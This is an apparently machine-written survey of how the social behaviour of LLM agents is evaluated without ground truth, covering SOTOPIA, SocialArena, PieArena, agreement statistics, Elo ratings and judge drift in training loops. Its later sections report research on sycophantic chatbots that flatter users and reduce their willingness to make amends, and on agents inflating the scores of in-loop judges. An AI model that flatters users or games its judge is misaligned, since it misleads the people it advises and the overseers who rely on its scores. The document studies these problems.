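# Evaluating the social behaviour of LLM agents without ground truth: human assessment, model judges and drift in training loops

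## Why social behaviour has no answer key

A social agent is a language model that takes part in an interaction and pursues a goal through what it says and does. Such agents bargain over prices, settle disputes, tutor, comfort, and work alongside people and other agents. Comparing or training these agents requires a measure of how well they behave. Most social tasks have no ground truth, meaning no correct answer that was set independently of the evaluator and can be used to check a score. Evaluators instead ask people for ratings, measure outcomes such as the agreed price, or prompt another language model to act as judge.

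In one task from *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), an agent has to sell a used BMW Z3 for at least $3,400. Suppose we add that the buyer is a friend. The agent could open at $4,200, lower the price slowly and point out that other buyers are interested. Or it could tell the friend roughly what the car has to fetch, propose $3,500 and reach a deal in a few turns. Say the first approach brings in $3,900 but leaves the friend feeling a little used, while the second brings in $3,500 and leaves the friend happy to deal again. Both sales meet the minimum. A seller who is short of rent may reasonably prefer the first outcome, and one who sees the friend every week may reasonably prefer the second.

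The same trade-off appears at scale. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 participants write prompts for negotiating agents and set every agent against every other, for about 120,000 negotiations. Warm agents reached deals more often and left better impressions on their counterparts. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, though, warm agents claimed less value and dominant agents claimed more. Which style is better depends on how bad a failed negotiation is and how much a good impression matters. The organisers judged agents on four measures rather than one: value claimed, value created, the counterpart's impression and the number of turns.

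### What stands in the way of a correct answer

The parties' goals conflict, and each party keeps its own goal private. In another SOTOPIA scenario, someone is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer's target is $80 and the seller's is $90, so no price satisfies both, and neither agent sees the other's instructions. An evaluator who reads both sets of instructions can work out how far each side got, but the instructions don't include a right price. Hindsight can also mislead the evaluator, because a concession that looks foolish to someone who knows the buyer's limit may have been sensible for a seller who didn't.

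The best move also depends on the partner, the other party in the episode (one complete interaction, from the first turn to the last). Zhou and colleagues give the example of asking a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls: an appeal to social norms may work on someone who values conformity, while a caring partner may respond better to an expression of feeling. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ALSO*, write the dependence down as an expected reward. In simplified form, for an action *a* in situation *s*,

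E[r | s, a] = Σ_b R(s, a, b) · π(b | s),

where *b* runs over the partner's possible actions, π(b | s) is the probability that the partner takes each one, and R is the resulting reward. Suppose that holding firm is worth 10 if the buyer stays and 0 if the buyer walks away, while conceding is worth 6 either way. Against a buyer who stays nine times in ten, firmness is worth 9 and is the better move. Against one who stays four times in ten it is worth 4 and is the worse one. The seller's words are identical in both cases.

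Because partners adapt during a conversation, an answer key listing the best reply to every kind of partner is possible only in principle. Li, Yi and colleagues gave their agents twelve social strategies, meaning ways of pursuing a goal with others, such as making an early concession or using an outside offer as pressure. Their selection method selected protecting the other side's dignity for one pairing of characters and jointly searching for mutual gains for another. When scores were averaged over all the scenarios, which combined different partners and situations, most of the strategies differed little, scoring between 3.86 and 4.00.

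Social behaviour can have consequences that a score for a single episode misses because they appear after it ends. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) ran a two-round negotiation study, reported in *The objective value of subjective value*. Negotiators who felt better about the first round achieved better economic results in the second, even after the researchers controlled for first-round economic results. Those feelings also predicted whether people wanted to negotiate with the same counterpart again, whereas first-round economic results did not.

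People also weigh the same results differently. In *What do People Value when they Negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu asked students, community members and negotiation practitioners what mattered to them. The answers fell into 20 categories, which negotiation theorists sorted into feelings about the outcome, the self, the process and the relationship. *KODIS* (2025), a collection of dispute dialogues, builds such differences into its scoring. Each participant has their own weight for every issue. To get a participant's score, each weight is multiplied by how favourably the issue was resolved, from 0 to 1, and the results are added up. The same settlement can therefore be good by one person's weights and poor by another's.

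A negotiator's experience of a deal also doesn't always match its financial result. In *Strategic Adaptation Under Contextual Change* (2026), negotiators who moved towards harder, value-claiming behaviour reported lower rapport (a regression coefficient of −1.01) and lower overall satisfaction (−0.62), with their own score and the joint result held constant. The change in behaviour did not reliably predict the objective outcome, so the lower satisfaction was not just disappointment at a bad deal. For similar reasons, *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) pairs a zero-sum price measure with a subjective one that includes interest in future transactions. The correct answer can depend on culture too. One benchmark in *Don't Box Me In* (2026) puts equivalent questions in several languages and keeps a separate correct label for each because the norms differ, so even where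 an answer key exists, it applies to only one community.

Unlike social behaviour, mathematics and programming have clear tests of correctness. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a program passes or fails its tests, whatever anyone thinks of the style. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, distinguish such hard verifiers from soft references, such as a fixed rubric or a teacher model, which are used where no crisp test of correctness exists. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SOTOPIA-RL* that a correct solution in mathematics usually needs correct intermediate steps, while a misleading claim in a negotiation may help to secure a better deal.

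Some social behaviour does have an answer key. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) uses 22 games, from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Werewolf, so that the rules decide every outcome. Parts of ordinary episodes can be checked too. A seller who lets the BMW go for $3,000 has failed the task, and an agent that gets a higher price, a happier friend and a quicker deal than its rival did better under any sensible weighting. There is no answer key when one agent is ahead on some counts and behind on others, as usually happens when two competent agents follow different strategies.

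### The SOTOPIA environment

Much of the evidence on judging social agents comes from SOTOPIA, a text-based role-play environment. Each task has a scenario that both agents can read, two characters, and a private goal for each character. Each character has an occupation, personality traits, values, a decision-making style and a secret. Zhou and colleagues generated 90 scenarios and 40 characters with GPT-4, checked them by hand, and drew five pairs of characters for each scenario, for a total of 450 tasks. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) still uses SOTOPIA, reporting results on 450 cases with a DeepSeek model as the judge.

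The relationship between the characters determines what the agents know about each other. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see each other's whole profile except the secret. Acquaintances see a few facts such as name and occupation, and strangers see nothing. The agents take turns, and on each turn an agent can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns. Zhou and colleagues chose this limit because people could normally finish most of the tasks within it.

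At the end, each agent receives a score on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Private information or intentions leaked |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws |
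| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Change in the relationship, status or reputation |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Short-term and long-term gains or losses |

Secret-keeping and rule-following have no positive range because Zhou and colleagues treat them as a baseline. An agent loses points for breaking the law but earns none for obeying it. The dimensions can also conflict. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that telling a secret may build trust, so the same confession can lower one score and raise another. In the original study, people rated a sample of episodes on these scales, and GPT-4's ratings followed theirs most closely on goal completion.

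### Averaging is a choice of values

Papers that use SOTOPIA often report an overall score, the plain mean of the seven dimensions. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* averages the scores on their native scales, while Li, Yi and colleagues first rescale every dimension to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling changes the scores but not the order of the agents, because every dimension spans ten points. The rescaled mean is the native mean divided by 10, plus 3/7, so a native mean of 3.0 becomes about 0.73. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) lists the financial range as 0 to 10 instead of −5 to 5, which raises the highest possible overall score from 40/7 to 45/7. Overall scores from different papers can be compared only after checking these conventions.

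The weights matter more than the scales. Return to the two car sellers and suppose that a judge gives them these scores:

| | Goal | Believability | Knowledge | Secret | Rules | Relationship | Financial | Plain mean | Mean with relationship counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm seller | 9 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 4 | 3.29 | 2.75 |
| Open seller | 9 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.14 | 2.88 |

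The firm seller scores three points higher than the open seller on money and two points lower on the relationship, so it wins if the two scores have equal weight. The open seller wins if a point of relationship is worth more than one and a half points of money. The transcripts don't determine the right weighting. Yu and colleagues suggest that it should depend on the setting, with the relationship weighted more heavily in therapeutic dialogue and knowledge more heavily in tutoring.

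Equal weights are not neutral either. If the judge had also marked goal completion by the sale price, the price would have counted twice. Dimensions whose scores hardly vary also have little influence on the ranking. With GPT-4 as the judge, the four models in the original SOTOPIA study all scored between −0.14 and −0.07 on secrets and on social rules, while their goal scores ranged from 4.10 to 7.62. Goal completion and believability account for about two thirds of the overall gap between the best model and the worst. A model could be noticeably more discreet than its rivals and gain almost nothing in the overall ranking.

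### What an LLM judge receives and returns

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare behaviour. In SOTOPIA, the prompt contains the episode, information about the character and its goal, and instructions for each dimension. For the relationship dimension, the judge must work out what the relationship was before the interaction and how it changed, then give an integer from −5 to 5, where zero means no change. The judge returns a written rationale and an integer score for each agent on each dimension. Scoring one item at a time on a scale is called pointwise judging.

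In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two episodes, and the judge picks the better one or, if the format allows, declares a tie. For the comparison to be fair, both agents should have played the same character with the same goal against the same partner. The judge no longer has to decide whether a performance deserves a 7 or an 8, but the result doesn't show how much better the winner was. Pairwise judging still has the weighting problem, because a judge that prefers the open seller has given friendship a weight without stating it. Both scoring and pairwise judging are subject to known biases of model judges, including a preference for longer answers and, in pairwise comparisons, for an answer in a particular position.

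Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its scores with people's. They use three kinds of statistic, which can give very different impressions of the same judge.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson's version uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only their ranks. Neither changes if one rater always scores higher by the same amount. If a person gives three episodes 3, 5 and 7 and a model judge gives them 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is 1 even though they never give the same score.

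Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose a person and a model judge each mark ten episodes as "goal met" or "goal not met". Both say "met" for seven episodes and "not met" for one. They disagree on the other two, each saying "met" for one of them. They therefore agree on eight out of ten, or 80 per cent. But each said "met" eight times, and two raters who said "met" that often at random would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time.

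Kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was available beyond chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Cohen's version, used here, calculates the chance level from how often each rater used each verdict. Randolph's free-marginal version, which Zhou and colleagues used for their human raters, assumes that every category is equally likely, so with two categories the chance level is 0.5. The same ten episodes then give a kappa of 0.6. A kappa is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the version and the number of categories.

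The level of aggregation matters just as much. In SocialGym, where the rules determine the winner, He and colleagues found that a judge using the SOTOPIA rubric agreed with the game outcome in 92.5 per cent of comparisons between players in the same episode, counting judge ties as half an agreement. Across the ten models, the judge's average scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the tournament ratings. Errors on single episodes partly cancel when many are averaged, so a judge can rank models very well and still be wrong about a fair number of conversations. It is also often clear from a game transcript who won, unlike in a conversation about selling a car to a friend.

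### From score to training signal

A judge's scores can be used to train models as well as rank them. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. The policy produces an utterance, the utterance receives a reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes actions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If four candidate replies score 4, 6, 6 and 8, the average is 6, so the update makes the reply that scored 8 more likely and the one that scored 4 less likely. A simpler method keeps only the episodes that pass some threshold and trains the model to imitate them.

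Social episodes add a difficulty because the score usually comes at the end and covers the whole conversation. Yu and colleagues have a language model read the finished episode and assign each utterance a share of the result, from 0 to 1. If the episode's goal score is 9, an utterance with a share of 0.5 receives 4.5. They do the same for other dimensions and combine the values in a weighted average. They then train a separate reward model to predict that average from the conversation so far, and this model supplies the rewards while the policy trains. The agent therefore learns the weights from the car example, along with the judge's mistakes.

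For this reason it matters whether a judge is inside the training loop, meaning that its scores are used to train the agent, or outside it. The judge gap is the in-loop judge's score minus the score that people or an outside judge give to the same episodes. Suppose that both scores start at 6.0 and that after several rounds of training the in-loop score is 8.5. If people give the episodes 6.8, the gap has grown to 1.7 but the agent has still improved. If people give them 5.2, the agent has got worse even though its in-loop score has risen.

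Score inflation means a growing judge gap, and true quality may still be rising while the gap grows. Self-loop degradation is a stronger claim. The term has no settled definition, but here it means that one model family generates and grades the behaviour over repeated rounds, and the quality of the agent or the judge falls by an outside standard while the family's own scores hold or rise. A model family is a set of models that share a developer's base model, training data, or a source model whose outputs they learned from. *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Yuan, Pang and colleagues, studies the most direct case of a self-grading loop, in which a single model writes the answers and also supplies its own rewards through a judging prompt.

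The closest established terms are model collapse and the self-consuming loop. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses them for models that retrain on their own outputs, which makes their text more templated and worsens their performance on rare cases early on. This can happen without a judge, but judges can also drift on their own. Li, Sun and Deng describe a judge that inferred its own criteria from each conversation and trained repeatedly on its own previous judgments. It accepted fewer and fewer of the same set of responses until it rejected nearly all of them. Because its scores fell, the case does not quite meet the definition of self-loop degradation, but a developer who saw only the acceptance rate could easily have blamed the responses.

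## Human ratings and votes

A developer who suspects that a model judge has drifted needs to compare it with something outside the training loop, usually human opinion. Researchers mainly collect this by asking people either to score whole episodes on a scale or to choose the better of two replies. These people have no answer key either, so the results depend on who they are, what they see and what the researchers tell them to value.

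### Scoring episodes on a scale

Zhou and colleagues used scale ratings for the human evaluation in SOTOPIA. They recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and tested 235 workers by having each score a sample episode. The researchers compared these scores with their own, which they treated as ground truth for this purpose, and two team members also read the workers' written reasons. The team accepted 43 of the workers.

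Two of these raters scored each of about 200 episodes, 42 of which had at least one human player. Each rater read the transcript, scored both agents on all seven dimensions using 11-point scales, and wrote a reason for every score. Rating an episode took 10 to 15 minutes, and raters earned $12.40 an hour. Zhou and colleagues averaged the two raters' scores. In every batch they also checked the quarter of the annotations with the lowest agreement, and had an episode rated again if the reasons ignored the guidelines.

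The guidelines explained the scales with examples. A relationship score of 5 meant something like strangers becoming best friends, so two people who had only reached an agreement should get 0 or 1. Winning a pizza from the other party was worth one financial point. Such examples make scores more comparable, but they also lead raters to use the researchers' valuations.

To measure agreement, Zhou and colleagues merged the 11 points into five equal bins and calculated Randolph's kappa, which came to 0.503. With five bins, this version of kappa sets chance agreement at 20 per cent, so 0.503 means that two raters chose the same bin about 60 per cent of the time. The overall figure is the plain mean of seven very different ones:

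| Dimension | Kappa, five bins | Implied share of pairs in the same bin |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | 0.95 | 96% |
| Social rules | 0.75 | 80% |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.71 | 77% |
| Goal completion | 0.38 | 51% |
| Knowledge | 0.37 | 49% |
| Believability | 0.20 | 36% |
| Relationship | 0.16 | 33% |

Raters agreed most on the scores for leaking secrets and breaking rules. Most agents do neither, so most raters enter a score at or near zero, and Randolph's kappa, which uses a fixed chance level, does not discount agreement when scores cluster in this way. Agreement was lowest on the relationship score, which decided between the firm car seller and the open one. The overall kappa rises to 0.595 when the scores are grouped into three bins instead of five.

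Screening probably also raised these figures. Testing whether workers agree with the researchers removes careless workers, but it can also remove careful ones who value a friendship differently. Even so, the ratings were good enough to distinguish agents whose performance differed widely. The average human rating for goal completion was 7.30 for GPT-4, 5.19 for GPT-3.5 and 4.27 for Llama 2.

### Choosing between two replies

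In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to vote instead. Each scenario in their benchmark, SocialArena, stops mid-conversation. In one, Alex, whose start-up has just raised money, meets Jamie, a former colleague whose employer is cutting staff. Jamie mentions answering emails at two in the morning. Two models, whose names the annotators don't see, each write what Alex thinks and then what Alex says next.

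An annotator chooses one of four labels: A is better, B is better, both are good, or both are poor. At least three annotators label each item, and the majority decides. If all three choose different labels, Wang and colleagues discard the item. Annotators label the reply separately from the reasoning behind it. They also have to write a critique that points to specific content, so "clearer" or "more thorough" is not an acceptable reason.

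The benchmark has 5,702 scenarios and 17,676 votes, or about three per scenario. Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 on recruiting and training the annotators, or about $7.50 per vote and $23 per scenario, which is a high price for judging one to three sentences of dialogue. They argue that the expense is necessary because model judges predict the human labels much worse than other people do.

Even in a simple vote, annotators need a definition of "better". Under the guidelines, they should prefer replies that are more empathetic, persuasive or emotionally intelligent, with exceptions. They should mark down a compromise that makes the character look weak and causes trouble later, and be wary of sympathy for someone who has cheated or stolen. These rules are defensible, but an annotator who believes a cheating partner deserves some kindness has to vote against that belief.

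All three annotators agreed on 39 per cent of the items, two agreed on 53 per cent, and all three differed on 8 per cent. Random voting among the four labels would give 6, 56 and 38 per cent. Counting one agreeing pair out of three for each two-to-one split, pairs of annotators agreed about 57 per cent of the time, which gives a Randolph's kappa of about 0.42. SOTOPIA's 0.503 comes from a different task with five categories, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but annotators were not close to unanimous in either study.

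Wang and colleagues also checked for two familiar biases, one from the length of a reply and one from its position. The winning reply was longer in 51 per cent of comparisons, so length hardly mattered. The reply in position B won 43.6 per cent of votes and the one in position A won 39.2 per cent, but this difference cancels out as long as each model appears equally often in both positions.

### Elo ratings

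A leaderboard needs one number per model, and Wang and colleagues get it from Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as one half. After each comparison, the rating moves towards the actual result S_A:

new R_A = R_A + K · (S_A − E_A).

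K sets the size of the step; 32 is a common choice. Turning the first formula round gives the gap that corresponds to a given win rate. For a model that wins 70 per cent of its comparisons,

R_A − R_B = 400 · log₁₀(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 147 points.

At that gap, the stronger model gains 9.6 points for a win and loses 22.4 for a defeat. If it wins seven of ten comparisons, its gains and losses both total 67.2 points, so the ratings stay the same.

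Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction, so a group of poor models can produce the same leaderboard as a group of good ones. SocialArena's labels distinguish two good replies from two poor ones, but the standard Elo formula counts both cases as ties.

Of the 15 models that Wang and colleagues compared, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao-Seed-1.8, all from late 2025 or January 2026, had the highest ratings, with little difference between them. Some models with similar scores on coding and science benchmarks had very different ratings in this comparison.

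### Rankings that change with the scenario

Elo assumes that each model has a single level of strength. To test this, Wang and colleagues ranked the models separately for each kind of scenario and used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings. This statistic is the share of model pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

Two rankings could differ only because each comes from a small number of votes. Wang and colleagues therefore split the data for each kind of scenario into random halves and compared the halves. The halves agreed well for conflicts, friendships, strangers, families, romance, role-play games and relations between superiors and subordinates. But rankings from different kinds of scenario agreed poorly, so the differences were mostly real. The rankings for workplaces, neighbours and business were close to the ranking for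 conflicts. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that many of those scenarios also involve a conflict.

A single leaderboard therefore averages over whatever mix of scenarios its makers chose. Suppose model X beats model Y in 70 per cent of conflicts but only 40 per cent of romantic conversations. In an equal mix, X wins 55 per cent of the time and leads by 35 Elo points. If four fifths of the conversations are romantic, X wins 46 per cent and trails by 28. Wang and colleagues sampled their scenarios evenly from categories such as formal and informal, or zero-sum and positive-sum, which gives broad coverage but doesn't match the conversations of any particular product. For choosing a companionship app's model, the friendship and romance rankings are more useful than the overall one.

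### How many episodes a comparison needs

The narrower rankings are less precise because they rest on fewer votes. The 5,702 scenarios give each of the 15 models about 760 comparisons, or about 76 per kind if they are spread evenly over ten kinds of scenario. A win rate measured on 76 comparisons has a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±11 percentage points.

For scale ratings, the usual formula for the number of episodes per agent is

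n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ is the difference that the evaluator wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the agents truly differ by half a point, then

n = 2 · 7.84 · 4 / 0.25 ≈ 250 episodes per agent.

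With two raters per episode, detecting a half-point difference between two agents takes about 1,000 ratings. At SOTOPIA's pace and pay, these would take roughly 170 to 250 hours and cost $2,100 to $3,100. Detecting a quarter-point difference would require four times as many ratings, hours and dollars.

Having both agents play the same tasks with the same partner reduces the number of episodes needed, because part of the variation affects both scores and drops out of the difference. When the two agents' scores on a task have a correlation of 0.5, about 125 tasks are enough. Extra raters help less than extra episodes. If three quarters of the variance comes from real differences between episodes and one quarter from the raters, a second rater reduces the requirement from about 250 episodes to 220 but raises the number of ratings from 250 to 440. Some episodes still need a second rater, because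 agreement can't be measured without one.

By the same calculation, with the same two error rates, it takes about 47 decisive votes to tell a 70 per cent win rate from an even contest, and about 780 to tell a 55 per cent win rate from one. SocialArena has 50 to 80 comparisons for each pair of models, which can be enough to establish a large gap between two particular models. Establishing small gaps near the top of the table depends on pooling each model's results against all the other opponents.

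### What the raters see and who they are

More votes reduce random error, but they don't correct a fault in the procedure that affects every vote, such as discarding contested items. Wang and colleagues discard the 8 per cent of SocialArena items on which all three annotators differed. These are among the items where people's social judgements diverge most, and removing them raises the share of annotator pairs that agree from 57 to 62 per cent without any change in the judgements themselves. Much of the disagreement also remains in the retained data. About 57 per cent of those items had one dissenter, and the majority rule records a two-to-one vote in the same way as a unanimous one.

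Wang and colleagues limited SocialArena to a single turn mainly because longer conversations cost more to annotate. Annotators therefore don't see how Jamie reacts to Alex's reply. But when Wang and colleagues sorted the written critiques by theme, they found that annotators often judged whether a reply would repair a relationship or settle a matter, which they can only predict from one turn. A model may write a warm sentence that looks excellent, then have nothing useful to add in the next five turns. SOTOPIA's raters could see this happen because they read episodes of up to 20 turns, but their scores also reflect how well the partner played.

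SocialArena's annotators were all native speakers of English or Chinese, in roughly equal numbers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the results. Majority voting makes such bias hard to detect. If most English speakers preferred a blunt refusal and most Chinese speakers a face-saving one, a panel of three would tend to choose the response preferred by whichever group had more members on it. The final label would not record the disagreement or the panel's make-up.

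In both studies the raters were observers who knew more than anyone in the conversation. SOTOPIA's raters saw both sides' private goals. SocialArena's annotators read the character's thoughts as well as the reply. Although they labelled the two separately, a considerate thought may make the reply seem kinder than it would to a real partner, who hears only the reply. Observers are also unaffected by the outcome, and Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft found that negotiators' own feelings predicted whether they wanted to deal with each other again.

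Asking the participants would capture those feelings. But a participant doesn't know what the other side would have accepted, and has a stake in being told they behaved well.

### Raters who reward flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user excessively. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how it affects people who ask for personal advice. They took four dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the person posting behaved badly. In all four, readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being the poster and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In a third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for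 eight turns with an affirming or a critical model.

Participants rated the affirming replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to use it again. They became more convinced that they were in the right, by 62 and 43 per cent in the imagined dilemmas and by 25 per cent in the live chats. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 28, 21 and 10 per cent lower, respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirmation.

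Two of the three experiments had appeared in a 2025 preprint of the same title. The third led some participants to believe that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. They rated the supposed human more highly, but an affirming reply shifted their judgement of the conflict about as much in both cases. Participants often described affirming models as "objective" or "fair", so asking raters to reward objectivity may not solve the problem.

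Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference in ratings could be a dislike of criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral model in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, using a second step to strip validating language from its replies. In one of their five studies, 500 people each had short conversations about a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, without being told which was which. When asked which model they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose the other models to say that theirs gave the most useful advice.

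Another of these studies followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters. Compared with the group given a neutral AI, the group given a sycophantic one found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them, but ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with real people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Ibrahim and colleagues had registered that last measure as exploratory, but a rating at the end of a conversation can't pick up this kind of effect.

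Making a chatbot more sycophantic doesn't always make people rate it more highly. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 participants a series of decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and for most of the decisions they then talked to a chatbot. The ordinary version was already sycophantic, as 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. When the researchers prompted it to be more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less keen to use the same chatbot again, though the evidence for this is weak.

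The results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared support with criticism, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a supportive chatbot with an even more supportive one. The latter's participants were also making choices about money and policy, where information was useful, rather than defending their conduct in a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. If so, users would rate a model higher if it moved from critical to supportive, but lower if it began to fawn outright.

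All these participants rated conversations about themselves. Raters in SOTOPIA and SocialArena judged exchanges between other people's characters, so the experiments don't show that those raters would reward flattery as much. The Reddit readers, who were also outsiders, had sided against the posters. The concern applies most directly to ratings from users. Cheng and colleagues warn that models tuned for immediate user satisfaction may drift towards appeasement.

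Not every effect of a warm reply on ratings is bias, though, because people's reactions are part of what social success means. Someone who comforts a friend has done badly if the friend feels misunderstood, even if the advice is sound. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people look to those close to them for emotional support and recognition, and that they received more of both from the sycophantic model than from the neutral one. An evaluation of comforting that removed the effect of feeling pleased to be understood would lose much of what it was supposed to measure.

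This reply is convincing about the user's own experience, but it doesn't cover the user's later relationships or the other person in the quarrel, who may never get an apology and has no vote. It also doesn't justify treating a rating of how the conversation felt as a rating of the advice. Evaluators can at least ask separately whether the person felt understood, whether the advice was useful, and what they now intend to do about the other party. Cheng and colleagues asked about both the quality of the reply and willingness to make amends, and found that people rated affirming replies higher but were less willing to make amends after reading them.

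## Measured outcomes and the choice of partner

Evaluators can measure results instead of relying on opinions: the price an agent obtained, whether it reached an agreement, how many games it won, or what its partner did later. Cheng and colleagues measured the last of these by counting how many participants apologised in writing after talking to a chatbot. Evaluators who disagree about an agent's manners can still agree on the price it obtained. But they have to decide which results to measure, and every result depends on the partner as well as the agent.

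### Scoring a negotiation by its payoffs

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, compared 13 language models on exercises adapted from business-school negotiation courses. Each side has a private utility function, which gives every possible contract a value, and a private walk-away value, which is what that side gets if the talks fail. A side's surplus, *s*, is the value of the deal minus its walk-away value. The two surpluses add up to the pie, *P*, and each side's pie share, *p*, is its part of the total:

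P = s₁ + s₂, and p₁ = s₁ / P.

Suppose the seller of the BMW has another offer of $3,400 and the buyer would pay up to $4,000. Any price in between divides a surplus of $600. At $3,900 the seller gets $500 of it, or 83 per cent, and at $3,500 the seller gets $100, or 17 per cent.

Parties who negotiate several issues can increase the total value of a deal, which is fixed when only the price is open. In one PieArena exercise, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm that must seek regulatory approval, and the inventor is more optimistic about approval than the firm is. If the inventor puts the chance at 60 per cent and the firm at 10 per cent, a $100,000 bonus that the firm pays only after approval has an expected value of $60,000 to the inventor and an expected cost of $10,000 to the firm. The bonus therefore adds $50,000 to the total value of the deal. An agent that negotiates only the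 upfront payment misses this gain.

Zhu and colleagues used three kinds of pairing. In mirror-play, two copies of a model negotiated, which tested how much value they could create together. In cross-play, different models competed. In human–model play, business students negotiated with GPT-5. The negotiations lasted up to six rounds, and the data include more than 25,000 transcripts of negotiations between models and 167 sessions with people.

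In a job negotiation, 23 pairs of students achieved an average of 87.4 per cent of the largest possible pie. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96.0 per cent, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0 per cent. When students sold a property to GPT-5 and had only the price to negotiate, GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the pie. In another job negotiation, against students who had just been coached for it, GPT-5 took 46.2 per cent, which was not significantly different from an even split.

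To rank the models, Zhu and colleagues fitted a relative of Elo that predicts pie shares instead of wins:

expected share of side 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = θ₁ − θ₂ + γx + φ.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' skills, γ is the effect of speaking first, x is +1 if side 1 speaks first and −1 otherwise, and φ is the advantage of side 1's role in that exercise. When a homeowner and a contractor haggled over a price, φ was 0.47, so their roles alone would lead two equally skilled models to split the pie about 62 to 38. Across all the exercises, the skill gap between the best and the worst of the 13 models was only 0.58. A model that always had the better role could look much stronger than it was, so every model played each role six times against every opponent.

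### When results mislead

The simplest outcome to measure is whether the parties reached a deal, but a high deal rate can hide poor bargaining. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached agreement in 99.9 per cent of the negotiations where a deal was possible, but scored only 0.522 for capturing the available surplus. Claude Opus 4.6, which also agreed at least 97 per cent of the time, scored 0.694. Similarly, in *From Chats to Markets* (2026), between 0.6 and 8.2 per cent of negotiations timed out, but the best model's overall score was 42.3, far below the theoretical maximum.

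Sometimes the right result of a negotiation is no deal. In one PieArena exercise, the buyer of a site insists on complete freedom to change its use, while the seller insists on preserving the current use, so no price can reconcile them. Zhu and colleagues used this exercise as an entry test and kept only models that walked away in every run.

Scoring only completed deals can favour agents whose negotiations often fail. Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents claimed less in each deal but earned more points overall in negotiations over several issues, because fewer of their talks broke down. For example, if failures count as zero, an agent that closes 95 per cent of its negotiations at an average of 48 points earns 45.6 points per negotiation, while one that closes 75 per cent at an average of 55 points earns 41.3. Leaving out the failures would make the second agent look better.

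Games have clear winners, but a win may not reflect social skill. *MINDGAMES* (2026) collected results for 944 agents in four text-based games. In Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles, rankings could depend mainly on an agent's ability to survive its opponents' errors. In Codenames, a word-clue game, they partly reflected how well agents followed the rules.

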